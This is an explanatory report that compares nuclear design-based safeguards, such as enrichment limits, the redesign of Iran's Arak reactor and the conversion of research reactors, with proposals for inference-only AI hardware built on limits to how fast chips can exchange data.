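# Nuclear reactor design and enrichment limits as precedents for inference-only AI hardware

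## Why limit what a facility can do, instead of only watching how it is used?

A design-based safeguard is a limit built into a facility's equipment, material or layout that makes forbidden use slower, harder or easier to detect. For decades, governments have used such limits to let countries run nuclear reactors and uranium enrichment plants while keeping them some distance from a bomb. AI governance researchers now propose something similar for data centers. A country could keep "inference-only compute", which is hardware that runs trained AI models but can't efficiently train new frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability).

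In both fields, the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work. Centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make bomb material, and chips that run a chatbot can also train its successor. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren (2026) calculates that fueling one large power reactor takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges running all year. By his estimate, those centrifuges could instead supply the uranium for about 15 bombs a year of the simplest type, or roughly twice as many of a more efficient type.

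Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likens AI training to uranium enrichment because each depends on an input (chips or uranium) that is hard to produce and that governments could therefore regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that both inputs are countable, expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. It also notes an important difference: border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but chips give off nothing comparable.

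### Banning, watching, or building in a limit

A ban is the simplest response, but it also gives up the most benefits. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, write that the centrifuge is "essentially impossible to abandon" because it is also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. A draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), discusses halting all production of new AI chips, but only as a fallback, because the world would lose the useful work those chips could have done.

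When a facility is only watched, its owner keeps the equipment and accepts inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, monitors facilities with inspections, more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and some 23,000 seals. The draft treaty describes its monitoring of chips as analogous. Such inspection deters violations by threatening to detect them early enough for other governments to act, as Wood and colleagues explain, but it doesn't physically stop anyone.

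*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 study for the US government, concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as nations ran their own atomic energy programs. Centrifuges later added to this concern, because an operator can switch a centrifuge plant from making reactor fuel to making uranium for weapons within days.

With AI, the bigger problem is that inspectors may have nothing to observe. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), an inspector at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces to tell them apart. Indirect signs such as power draw are of limited help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give an illustrative case in which training keeps chips 40 percent busy and serving users keeps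 them 20 percent busy. A cheating government could throttle its training to 20 percent so that it looked like serving users. The run would then take twice as long or need twice the chips, which a determined state might well accept.

A design-based safeguard works on the equipment itself, so that breaking the rule requires a physical step. Scher and Thiergart's main example is to wire chips into small groups, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. An inspector can then check cables and switches without seeing anyone's code, data or model. Wood and colleagues suggest a nuclear counterpart: store enriched uranium away from the plant as an oxide, a form that centrifuges can't take in, so that anyone wanting to enrich it further must first fetch it and convert it back. (They add that this helps only with small plants. A large one could race to a bomb from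 unenriched uranium.)

In both examples someone still has to watch, but the limit changes what they watch for. A new cable or a missing drum of oxide is much easier to recognize than a suspicious computation.

### Uranium, centrifuges and plutonium

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, versions of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235 (U-235), which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The other 99.3 percent is uranium-238 (U-238), which can't sustain one on its own. Enrichment means raising the share of U-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to around 5 percent U-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent.

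International practice classes uranium enriched to less than 20 percent as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). The threshold has some basis in physics. According to Holdren, an explosive becomes possible in theory at about 20 percent, but is hardly possible in practice because it would need so much uranium.

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. Operators fill it with uranium hexafluoride gas. The spin pushes the heavier molecules, which contain U-238, outward slightly more strongly, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in U-235. A single machine handles very little gas and cannot enrich uranium from its natural 0.7 percent U-235 to reactor grade. Barzashka and Oelrich explain in *Enrichment Cascades* that plants therefore pipe thousands of machines together into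 cascades. Connecting machines in series raises the enrichment, and connecting them in parallel raises the flow. Wood and colleagues write that even early centrifuges can reach weapons grade with 30 to 40 stages in series.

Engineers measure the sorting effort in separative work units (SWU). On Holdren's assumptions, a kilogram of fuel enriched to 5 percent takes about 7 SWU, and a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes about 202.

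Reactor fuel is further along the way to a bomb than those figures suggest. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes nearly 20 kilograms of 5 percent fuel to make, and Holdren calculates that producing that fuel takes 71 percent of the total enrichment work. That share is less surprising given that enriching to 5 percent removes most of the unwanted atoms. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235, and 5 percent fuel has 19.

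Plutonium, the other bomb material, comes from reactors. When an atom of U-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 over the following hours and days, so any reactor with U-238 in its fuel makes some plutonium. Part of it fissions in the reactor and adds to the power output. The rest stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Reactor and fuel designs differ a good deal in how hard they make it to obtain plutonium for a bomb. Specialists call this difficulty proliferation resistance.

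To plan its inspections the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out that a state could make one bomb. The figure is 25 kilograms of U-235 contained in HEU, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, and it allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into finished bomb components:

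| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| HEU or plutonium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure HEU or plutonium compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| HEU or plutonium inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent U-235 | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that every other part of the bomb and every workshop is ready, so they are close to a worst case. They also show that limiting a state to LEU keeps it months further from a bomb than if it held HEU metal, whatever its intentions.

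### Chips, weights and gradients

An AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training sets or changes the weights, and inference runs the model with its weights fixed to produce answers. AI chips do both, and they exchange data over links that together are called the interconnect.

A large training run uses thousands of chips, which typically hold many copies of the same model. Each copy processes its own batch of data and calculates gradients, numbers that indicate how each weight should change. The copies then have to pool their gradients before the next step. Otherwise they would become separate models, each trained on only a small part of the data. There is about one gradient for every weight, so the messages are enormous, and in ordinary training the copies send them every few seconds.

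Inference has no such step. One user's answer doesn't depend on what another copy of the model is generating for someone else, so each copy can work behind a low-bandwidth connection. Only tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate, go in and out.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much data a group of chips must send and receive to train or serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, each group would send about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at every step and receive as much back. At roughly one step every ten seconds, that is more than 100 billion bytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving users needs about 1.4 million bytes per second. These estimates are rough, but even if they were off by a factor of a hundred, training would still need far more bandwidth than serving users.

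The gap is widest for pre-training, the first and largest phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and its weights are adjusted to favor the attempts that score well. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention LoRA, a technique that trains only a small fraction of the weights and so sends much less traffic. They leave open whether limits on interconnect would stop either method. The draft treaty's definition of a training run does cover reinforcement learning, so the legal boundary between training and inference may differ from a technical one based on network traffic.

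### Misusing a declared site and hiding another

A government can break its promises at a site inspectors know about or at one they don't. For uranium, analysts call the first breakout and the second sneak-out. Gary Samore of Brandeis University describes breakout as making weapons-grade uranium as fast as possible at declared plants while trying to delay detection.

Wood and colleagues describe two ways to make highly enriched uranium in a plant built for low-enriched uranium. In batch recycling, the operator feeds the plant's low-enriched product back through the same cascades, and highly enriched uranium starts to appear within days. The operator can instead rebuild the cascades with more stages, which uses the machines more efficiently, but replacing the complicated pipework could take weeks or months before enrichment begins.

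History suggests that hidden sites deserve at least as much attention as declared ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) looked at states that broke their nuclear obligations and found that each had concealed activities it should have reported, and that none had openly diverted declared material under inspection. Iran had one secret facility running and two more under construction when its program became public in August 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence agencies judged that if Iran chose to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities than declared ones.

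Centrifuge plants are easy to hide. A typical one draws about 160 watts per square meter, similar to a food services building. Wood and colleagues estimate that a covert plant for the final stage of enrichment to weapons grade could fit into 500 square meters.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the early IAEA inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, every one of those weapons programs was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close to building one, and governments responded by giving inspectors wider powers. Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system.

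A secret data center poses a similar problem. The draft treaty rates sites with 100,000 advanced chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably easy, those with 1,000 as uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 as difficult. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than search for buildings.

A limit built into a declared site does not directly constrain a hidden one, but the hidden site can use material taken from the declared one. A covert enrichment plant can produce highly enriched uranium much faster if it starts with low-enriched uranium from a declared stock. Similarly, chips removed from a capped data center could be rewired elsewhere without the cap, so a limit on wiring would also require a reliable count of the chips.

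### Four questions to ask of any limit

Limits on what a facility can do rest on different things. Some rest on physics, because nobody can make a bomb from uranium enriched to 5 percent without enriching it further. Others rest on engineering, such as the pipework that fixes how a cascade enriches. A limit based on the gap between training traffic and inference traffic rests largely on how developers currently train models, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin count among the method's main drawbacks. If someone published a better algorithm, such a limit could stop working even though nobody had changed the cabling or broken a rule.

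Limits also burden honest users, by raising their costs or preventing some legitimate uses. Enrichment is a small part of the price of nuclear power, and Wood and colleagues estimate that even at three times the market rate it would add less than 10 percent to the final cost. They give more weight to resentment, since many states see the nuclear rules as unfair to those without weapons. For chips, Scher and Thiergart expect a well-set cap to have little effect on text services, but it might rule out generating images and video, which contain more data than text.

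Limits differ in how fast the owner can undo them. Re-piping an enrichment cascade takes weeks or months, but swapping networking equipment is much quicker. Scher and Thiergart treat this speed as both a merit and a weakness. Governments could relax the cap if large training runs became safe, but a government that changed its mind about the agreement could also remove the cap almost at once. They cite the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example of such a reversal.

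How useful the delay is depends on the last question, how soon anyone would notice. Suppose a limit takes four weeks to undo. Other governments would get nearly four weeks of warning if a camera caught the work on the first day, but an inspector who visits every two months may arrive after the limit has been undone. The time needed for the forbidden work itself adds to the warning. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty allows clusters of chips to go unmonitored up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. A cluster that size would need about two years to complete a training run large enough to be prohibited.

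## What makes a reactor proliferation resistant?

Most specialists use a definition of proliferation resistance that came from an IAEA meeting in Como, Italy, in 2002. *Proliferation Resistance* (Pilat, 2009) reports that the definition covers anything that makes it harder for a country's own government to get nuclear weapons by diverting material from a nuclear system, producing undeclared material there, or misusing the technology. The definition excludes theft by terrorists, although some features that hinder a government hinder thieves even more.

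The IAEA distinguishes intrinsic features from extrinsic measures. Intrinsic features come from a system's technical design, such as fuel that yields little plutonium. Extrinsic measures come from what states decide and promise, such as accepting inspectors or contracting to send used fuel abroad. The two categories overlap a little, because the IAEA also counts as intrinsic any design feature that makes extrinsic measures easier to apply. A fuel pond laid out so that an inspector's camera can see all of it would qualify.

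### Denaturing

The early version of this idea was much more ambitious. In 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stated that U-235 and plutonium "can be denatured", meaning that a producer could mix in something that spoiled them for bombs but left them almost as good for reactors. Time magazine called this claim the "heart & soul" of the plan, which proposed to distribute the denatured material freely. The method was secret. Within two weeks of the report's publication, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had to convene a group of the project's leading scientists to review how much safety denaturing offered.

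The method for uranium is now well known. Diluting U-235 with enough U-238 produces low-enriched uranium, but anyone who can enrich uranium can reverse the dilution. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged this but treated the difficulty of doing so as a safeguard. It expected the work to require complex plants and considerable engineering skill, though on a smaller scale than the wartime factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Centrifuges made that safeguard much weaker, because a hidden plant for the last stage of enrichment could fit in a modest building.

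Plutonium was harder to denature. The obvious denaturant is plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for long periods. It gives off stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. That makes a bomb harder to design but not impossible, and the IAEA applies its planning figure of 8 kilograms to plutonium of almost any isotopic mix. Mixing plutonium with other elements is an even weaker barrier, because a chemical plant can remove them. Pilat objects to denaturing and its successors on the grounds that most states could process the material and remove whatever made it unattractive.

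The plan also failed diplomatically. The United States took a version of it, known as the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946 but did not win support, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### Scoring reactors

Interest revived in the late 1970s with two large studies of alternative reactors and fuels, the US Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program and the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. A US Department of Energy task force studied the subject again in 2000. According to Pilat, such studies reinforced the view that no simple technical fix exists, but the people who wrote them still placed great hope in proliferation resistance.

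Later work tried to measure resistance instead of looking for a cure. The Generation IV International Forum, in which governments cooperate on new reactor types, developed a method that starts from the routes a state could take to get weapons material out of a given system. Analysts then rate each route on six measures:

- how technically difficult it is
- what it costs
- how long it takes
- how useful the resulting material is for a bomb
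- how likely inspectors are to detect it
- how efficiently inspectors can use their staff and equipment

The last two concern inspection, so even a method for comparing reactor designs considers more than the design. The IAEA's parallel effort, the International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles (INPRO), published its own assessment manual in 2008.

A US National Academies study for the government found that officials had rarely used frameworks for scoring proliferation resistance to make policy. Experts supply most of the ratings, which the frameworks combine into a result such as high, medium or low that can look more objective than it is. Officials told the study committee that the frameworks had not revealed problems they didn't already know about. The committee found the methods useful for comparing fuel cycles and for finding where inspection would help most, but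 it did not support a larger research program.

### What a designer can change

Plutonium production depends on spare neutrons. Each fission releases two or three, and one of them has to cause the next fission. U-238 absorbs many of the others and turns into plutonium. A designer can reduce plutonium production by using enriched fuel, which puts less U-238 in the core. Fuel enriched to 3.67 percent has about 26 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, less than a fifth of the ratio in natural uranium.

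Designers can't push this too far. Above 20 percent, the fresh fuel is itself highly enriched uranium, and a government could skip the plutonium and go after the fuel. (Many older research reactors had exactly this problem, and a separate international effort has been converting them to lower enrichment.)

A reactor's power sets its rate of fission, so a reactor running at half the power on the same fuel makes roughly half as much plutonium per day. A research reactor that is much more powerful than its stated purpose requires therefore has spare capacity for making plutonium.

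How suitable the plutonium is for weapons depends largely on burnup, the amount of energy the operator draws from each kilogram of fuel before removing it. Plutonium-239 forms first, and the longer it stays in the core, the more of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Weapon designers want plutonium that is more than about 93 percent plutonium-239, which requires short irradiation. A reactor designed for long irradiation normally yields plutonium less suited to weapons, but its operator can still remove the fuel early. Early removal is easiest to disguise in a reactor that can refuel while running, because it doesn't require an unexpected shutdown that others could notice.

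Research reactors also have channels where operators expose samples to neutrons, for instance to make medical isotopes. An operator could instead put uranium in these channels and produce plutonium outside the fuel. Fewer or smaller channels would limit both plutonium production and the research the reactor can support.

Finally, anyone who wants the plutonium must extract it from the used fuel. The fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control in shielded rooms called hot cells, so the size and number of hot cells limit what a site can do with it. Pilat notes that the radiation deters theft but also interferes with the measurements inspectors use to account for the material.

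### The redesign of Iran's Arak reactor

The clearest example is a research reactor near the Iranian city of Arak. Iran began building it in the 2000s to run on natural uranium, with heavy water as the moderator, which slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions. Heavy water contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen and absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor can run without enriched fuel. Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that the original design could easily have produced plutonium that Iran might eventually have used in a weapon, though Iran denies seeking one.

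The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), required a different reactor on the same site. Under *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the new core would still use heavy water, but its thermal power could not exceed 20 megawatts, and its fuel would contain uranium enriched to at most 3.67 percent. The attached design table lists about 850 grams of plutonium-239, at a purity of about 78 percent, at the end of a cycle of roughly 250 days.

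Dividing 850 grams by 0.78 gives about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium of all isotopes per cycle. At that rate, producing the IAEA's 8 kilograms would take just over seven cycles, or about five years, even without pauses for refueling.

Annex I gives no matching figure for the original design, but a rule of thumb allows a rough comparison. A reactor fueled with natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day (one megawatt of heat sustained for a day). The original reactor was rated at 40 megawatts.

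| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 40 MW | 20 MW |
| Fuel | Natural uranium | Up to 3.67 percent U-235 |
| Heat produced in 250 days at full power | 10,000 megawatt-days | 5,000 megawatt-days |
| Plutonium produced in that time | Roughly 9 kg | About 1.1 kg |
| Plutonium per megawatt-day | Roughly 0.9 g | About 0.2 g |

The figure for the original design is consistent with common outside estimates during the negotiations, which were usually enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. The redesign cut production by a factor of about eight, with a factor of two from halving the power and a factor of four from changing the core and fuel.

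The purity of the plutonium matters less than the quantity. Iran promised that the reactor would not make weapons-grade plutonium "in normal operation", which does not cover an operator who removes the fuel early. That operator would get purer plutonium but less of it from each load, so they would need many more loads. Each full load contains about 350 kilograms of uranium oxide in some 78 assemblies. Even on the normal schedule, collecting 8 kilograms of plutonium would require processing around 570 used assemblies.

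The redesign also kept 25 channels for samples, with one at the center, twelve more inside the core and twelve around its edge. The 1.1 kilograms covers only plutonium made in the fuel, so anything an operator bred in those channels would be additional. For the channels, the agreement relied on extrinsic measures. Iran had to tell the IAEA which isotopes it planned to make and how it planned to run the reactor, and the agency would monitor the operation.

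Other terms limited Iran's ability to extract the plutonium. For 15 years, Iran would not reprocess used fuel or build plants able to separate plutonium from it. New hot cells had to be smaller than 6 cubic meters unless a joint commission of the parties approved a larger one. For as long as the reactor existed, Iran would send all used fuel from it abroad within a year of unloading or whenever the receiving country judged it safe to move.

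The shipping requirement may have mattered as much as the new core. If shipments left within the year, Iran would never have had more than about 3 kilograms of the reactor's plutonium in the country, including the plutonium in the core. Without shipments, the redesigned reactor would have accumulated enough for a bomb in five years. Even with shipments, the original core would have produced more than 8 kilograms in a single 250-day run.

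To stop Iran from returning to the old design, the agreement required it to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the core, and fill its openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify that it was unusable. Iran also agreed to make no more natural-uranium fuel for that design and to keep its existing supply under continuous IAEA monitoring. In return, the other parties agreed to help Iran design and build the new reactor, and an international partnership would make the reactor's first load of fuel abroad.

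### What became of the reactor

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later and stopped implementing them altogether in February 2021. Newsday reports that in 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, a senior Iranian nuclear official, claimed on state television that Iran had bought spare parts to replace the section filled with concrete. If that was true, the concrete would have delayed a return to the old design but not prevented it.

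Iran seems to have kept the new design anyway. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began in May 2024 to convert 650 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride into oxide for the reactor's fuel. A year later, more than three years after giving up the agreement's limits, it had made fuel pellets containing 129 kilograms of uranium. It had also made dummy fuel assemblies for testing and told the agency that it expected to start operating the reactor in 2026. Once a country has rebuilt a reactor around a particular kind of fuel, it has practical reasons to keep using that fuel, whatever happens to the agreement.

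The extrinsic measures proved less durable. Inspectors could still visit the reactor, and last did so on 14 May 2025, but Iran had not let them monitor its heavy water production or stocks since February 2021.

On 19 June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's Arak reactor. The reactor was still under construction and held no nuclear material, so the IAEA expected no release of radiation (*Update on Developments in Iran*, 2025). According to Dawn, the Israeli military said it had aimed at the reactor's core seal, which it called "a key component in plutonium production". NDTV's *Satellite Images Show Massive Damage To Iran's Arak Nuclear Facility* (2025) reports that the upper part of the dome collapsed and that Israel aimed to prevent Iran from restoring the reactor for military use.

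The strikes also damaged the neighboring heavy water production plant. After a second attack in March 2026, the IAEA judged the plant severely damaged and out of operation, as Al Arabiya's *Iran’s heavy water production plant no longer operational, IAEA says* (2026) reports. As of June 2026, inspectors had not visited the reactor since May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

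The reactor never ran under either design, so there is no record of how well the new core would have resisted deliberate misuse by its operator. The Israeli attack shows that the redesign failed to reassure at least one government, which worried about what Iran might turn the reactor into as well as what the current design could produce.

### PRO-X

The US government now offers similar design help to countries that have no dispute with it. In 2019 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs US nuclear weapons and nonproliferation programs, set up a program called PRO-X. The NNSA fact sheet *Proliferation Resistance Optimization (PRO-X)* describes a team that helps foreign partners design research reactors that make less weapons material and perform as well or better. It reports about 11 planned reactors in 10 countries.

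*Proliferation Resistance Optimization in Review* (Sallee, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's methods. The team matches a reactor's size and performance to its stated purpose. It schedules fuel movements around the core so that the operator uses the fuel more fully and produces less weapons material at the same power. It also helps partners plan hot cells and glove boxes that are adequate for the declared work but would not allow illicit work. The paper calls this a "win-win-win" for operators, vendors and regulators. Sallee, Iyer and colleagues work for the agency that runs the program, so their assessment is not independent.

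In mid-2024 PRO-X started a project on advanced power reactors, many of which use unfamiliar fuels such as molten salt or billiard-ball-sized pebbles. *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology*, by Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues, lists 12 draft attributes to calculate for each design. Some describe the reactor, such as how much new fissile material it makes per megawatt each year and how many items an operator would have to remove to obtain one significant quantity. Others describe the material, including how many days it would take to convert to metal and how much heat and radiation it would give off. The last attribute covers features that could help an operator cheat, such as refueling during operation and spare room for irradiating samples.

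The team is testing the list on five types of reactor, using computer simulations of normal running and specific kinds of misuse. The misuse simulations are important because, as the Arak example shows, a figure for normal operation may reveal little about what a determined operator could do. The units also matter, because a per-megawatt measure would credit the Arak redesign for its fourfold improvement in fuel and core but not for halving the power. Another attribute on the list, the total stock of nuclear material at the site, does not adjust for power.

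Unlike the IAEA, the project counts only intrinsic features and leaves out safeguards agreements and other outside measures. This makes the results easier to calculate and repeat, and a reactor developer can act on them directly. But a government can't tell from a good score whether it is safe to sell a particular reactor to a particular country.

By summer 2026 NNSA was preparing to offer American companies this help with proliferation resistance too. It had already advised ten of them on security and safeguards, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026). As an example of proliferation resistance, *DNN Sentinel* describes a core optimized to produce less plutonium, which would also make the used fuel simpler to manage.

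### Is any of this worth doing?

Pilat writes that the hope of making peaceful nuclear energy resistant to proliferation has returned again and again "with little practical consequence". Proliferation resistance measures cannot physically stop a state that has decided to build a bomb, but they can make the work harder, slower and more expensive, mainly for states without much advanced technology. Calling a design proliferation resistant invites people to think it is proliferation proof, which Pilat says is far from true. The National Academies committee agreed that no fuel cycle is proliferation proof and that a capable, highly motivated state will get past the barriers.

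Pilat also raises a fairness problem. If these features do little to restrain advanced industrial states, those states may argue that only less advanced countries need them. Those countries would then have reason to see the features as another way of dividing the world into two classes. Pilat expects cheap measures that barely affect operations to have the best chance of acceptance.

The best reply to the skeptics is that design features are valuable because they help inspectors, a view Pilat largely shares. These features can close off some routes to bomb material and make the others slower or easier to detect. An early exercise with the Generation IV method supported this view, suggesting that the probability of detection was among the more important measures. Planning for inspection also costs less before construction than after it. For example, NNSA says that drilling a hole through a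 nuclear facility's wall for an IAEA camera could cost more than $100,000.

Iran's Arak reactor suggests that proliferation resistance depends partly on inspection. Inspectors at the original reactor would have had to watch every fuel load, because one long run could yield enough plutonium for a bomb. At the redesigned reactor, Iran would have had to hold back used fuel for years, or unload the core far ahead of schedule and keep requesting more fuel. Either would have been hard to hide from an inspector with regular access. Without inspections, the smaller core would still have slowed Iran down, but other governments could not have counted on learning in time that Iran had begun collecting plutonium for a bomb.

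## How were research reactors moved off weapons-grade fuel?

Research reactors produce neutrons, which scientists use to study materials, test reactor fuels and make medical isotopes. For decades many of these reactors ran on uranium enriched to around 93 percent, a grade suitable for weapons. Since 1978 the United States has led an effort to replace that fuel with uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. The redesigned Arak reactor never ran, but converted research reactors have been operating for more than forty years.

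### How weapons-grade fuel spread

Many experiments need an intense stream of neutrons, so designers want a small core that produces a lot of power. Such a core needs a high density of U-235, which HEU provides because nearly all its uranium atoms are U-235.

At the 1955 Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva, the United States offered other countries research reactors with fuel enriched to 20 percent. It began exporting highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 1958, mainly to improve the reactors' performance, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). Operators could have kept the lower enrichment by packing more uranium into each piece of fuel, but someone would first have had to develop that fuel, while HEU worked in the existing designs. The Soviet Union also exported HEU fuel but capped its enrichment at 80 percent.

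These exports put bomb material in civilian hands. A 40-megawatt reactor running on weapons-grade uranium needs about 30 kilograms of fresh fuel a year, roughly the amount the IAEA assumes is needed for one bomb. The owner's government could divert the fuel, or thieves could steal it from the reactor site, which is often a small institution that can't afford military-style security. Fresh fuel is the biggest worry because, unlike used fuel, it isn't radioactive enough to deter anyone from handling it.

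In 1978 the US Department of Energy set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors program. It originally aimed to end American HEU exports by converting reactors the United States had supplied to other countries. By the mid-1980s it also covered domestic reactors, for a total of about 70. The Soviet Union quietly began a similar program in 1980, at first lowering the enrichment of fuel for its exported reactors to 36 percent. After the attacks of September 2001 the American program focused more on terrorism, and from 2004 it included reactors that neither country had designed.

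### Why 20 percent?

The critical mass of a material is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For a bare sphere of uranium, it is about 50 kilograms at enrichments above 90 percent U-235 and well over ten times that near 20 percent. Critical mass rises steeply but smoothly as enrichment falls, with no jump at 20 percent, so it can't alone explain why regulators chose that threshold.

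Plutonium is part of the reason, because less enriched fuel produces more of it. The National Academies committee compared two 40-megawatt reactors:

| Fuel | Plutonium produced per year | Risk from fresh fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 8 kg | Very low |
| Weapons-grade uranium | Less than 0.1 kg | About 30 kg of HEU needed per year |

A research reactor could supply enough material for roughly one bomb a year at either extreme of enrichment, as uranium at the high end or plutonium at the low end. Detailed analyses found that the two materials together are least attractive for weapons when the fuel is enriched to about 20 percent. Performance improves with enrichment, so converted reactors generally use 19.75 percent.

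The 20 percent limit also reflects a commercial compromise. In *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) describe a 1954 study by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for the US Atomic Energy Commission. The commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent was unusable in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could be used if there was enough of it. It still allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, partly because it worried that reactors with less enriched fuel would cost more. But it required each export to be too small to matter for a weapon.

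Later US security rules dropped the condition on quantity and exempted any amount of uranium below 20 percent. The reasons are still classified. The IAEA also adopted the 20 percent line and classes uranium below it as unusable in an explosive without further processing.

The 20 percent limit is a weaker barrier for a country that can enrich uranium, because producing uranium just under that limit already takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Converting reactors to fuel below the limit therefore works best against thieves and governments without enrichment plants.

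### Fitting more uranium into the same plate

A typical research reactor uses fuel in thin plates, each with a layer of uranium-bearing material between two sheets of aluminum. If uranium enriched to 93 percent U-235 is replaced with uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, each plate needs about 4.7 times as much uranium to hold the same amount of U-235. The operator could make the core bigger instead, but the neutrons would then be spread over a larger volume, making the reactor less useful for experiments.

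Fuel developers therefore looked for materials with more uranium in each cubic centimeter. This table shows the density a plate would need after conversion, using approximate practical limits for each type of fuel:

| Uranium density with 93 percent fuel | Density needed with 19.75 percent fuel | Fuel that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 g/cm³ | 3.8 g/cm³ | Uranium silicide particles in aluminum (up to about 4.8) |
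| 1.5 g/cm³ | 7.1 g/cm³ | Uranium-molybdenum particles in aluminum (up to about 8) |
| 3.0 g/cm³ | 14.1 g/cm³ | Solid uranium-molybdenum foil (about 15) |

Real reactors need slightly more than these figures, because the added U-238 absorbs neutrons and the operator must compensate with extra U-235.

Silicide fuel, available from the late 1980s, was dense enough for many reactors. The most demanding ones needed denser fuel, so developers turned to alloys of uranium and molybdenum. They first tried dispersing alloy particles in aluminum, as they had done with silicide. In 2006 that fuel failed irradiation tests, in which sample plates are exposed to operating conditions inside a working reactor. American developers then moved to a solid foil of the alloy, which has no aluminum mixed in but requires a new manufacturing process.

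Each new fuel has to pass a series of such tests before a regulator will approve it. In 2009 the US program expected to qualify the foil by 2011, but by 2015 the target had moved to 2022. In early 2024, Dix described four more years of irradiation for the final demonstration (*NRC Commission Meeting on the Research and Test Reactors Regulatory Program*, 2024).

Some of this delay came from poor planning. The National Academies committee found that the program had chosen the fuel without seriously considering how to manufacture it, recycle the scrap or dispose of the used fuel. The companies that would make the fuel had little involvement in developing it. The committee also found no credible estimate of what the new fuel would cost.

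### What the count of 111 includes

NNSA, which now runs the program, announced the program's latest milestone in *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* also gives a total of 111, but this is not the number of reactors that switched to LEU.

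The program's total includes closed reactors as well as converted ones. Around 2020 the IAEA counted 71 conversions and 28 closures, with 72 reactors still running on HEU, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. Very few of the closures resulted from efforts to eliminate HEU. Most of these reactors were obsolete, had no current mission or cost too much to keep running. Closures also made the program's progress look steadier than it was. Conversions fell from 18 in 2004 through 2008 to 9 in 2009 through 2014, while closures rose from 6 to 17.

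The total also includes plants that make medical isotopes. The first 109 entries were 104 reactors and five isotope facilities, according to NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*. The next two were both for the Kyoto University Critical Assembly in Japan, which has three cores. NNSA counted one core as number 110 in 2024 and the other two together as number 111 in 2025. The total of 111 therefore includes 106 reactor entries, two of them for Kyoto. It probably also leaves out some reactors that shut down, because the program didn't count closures before 2004.

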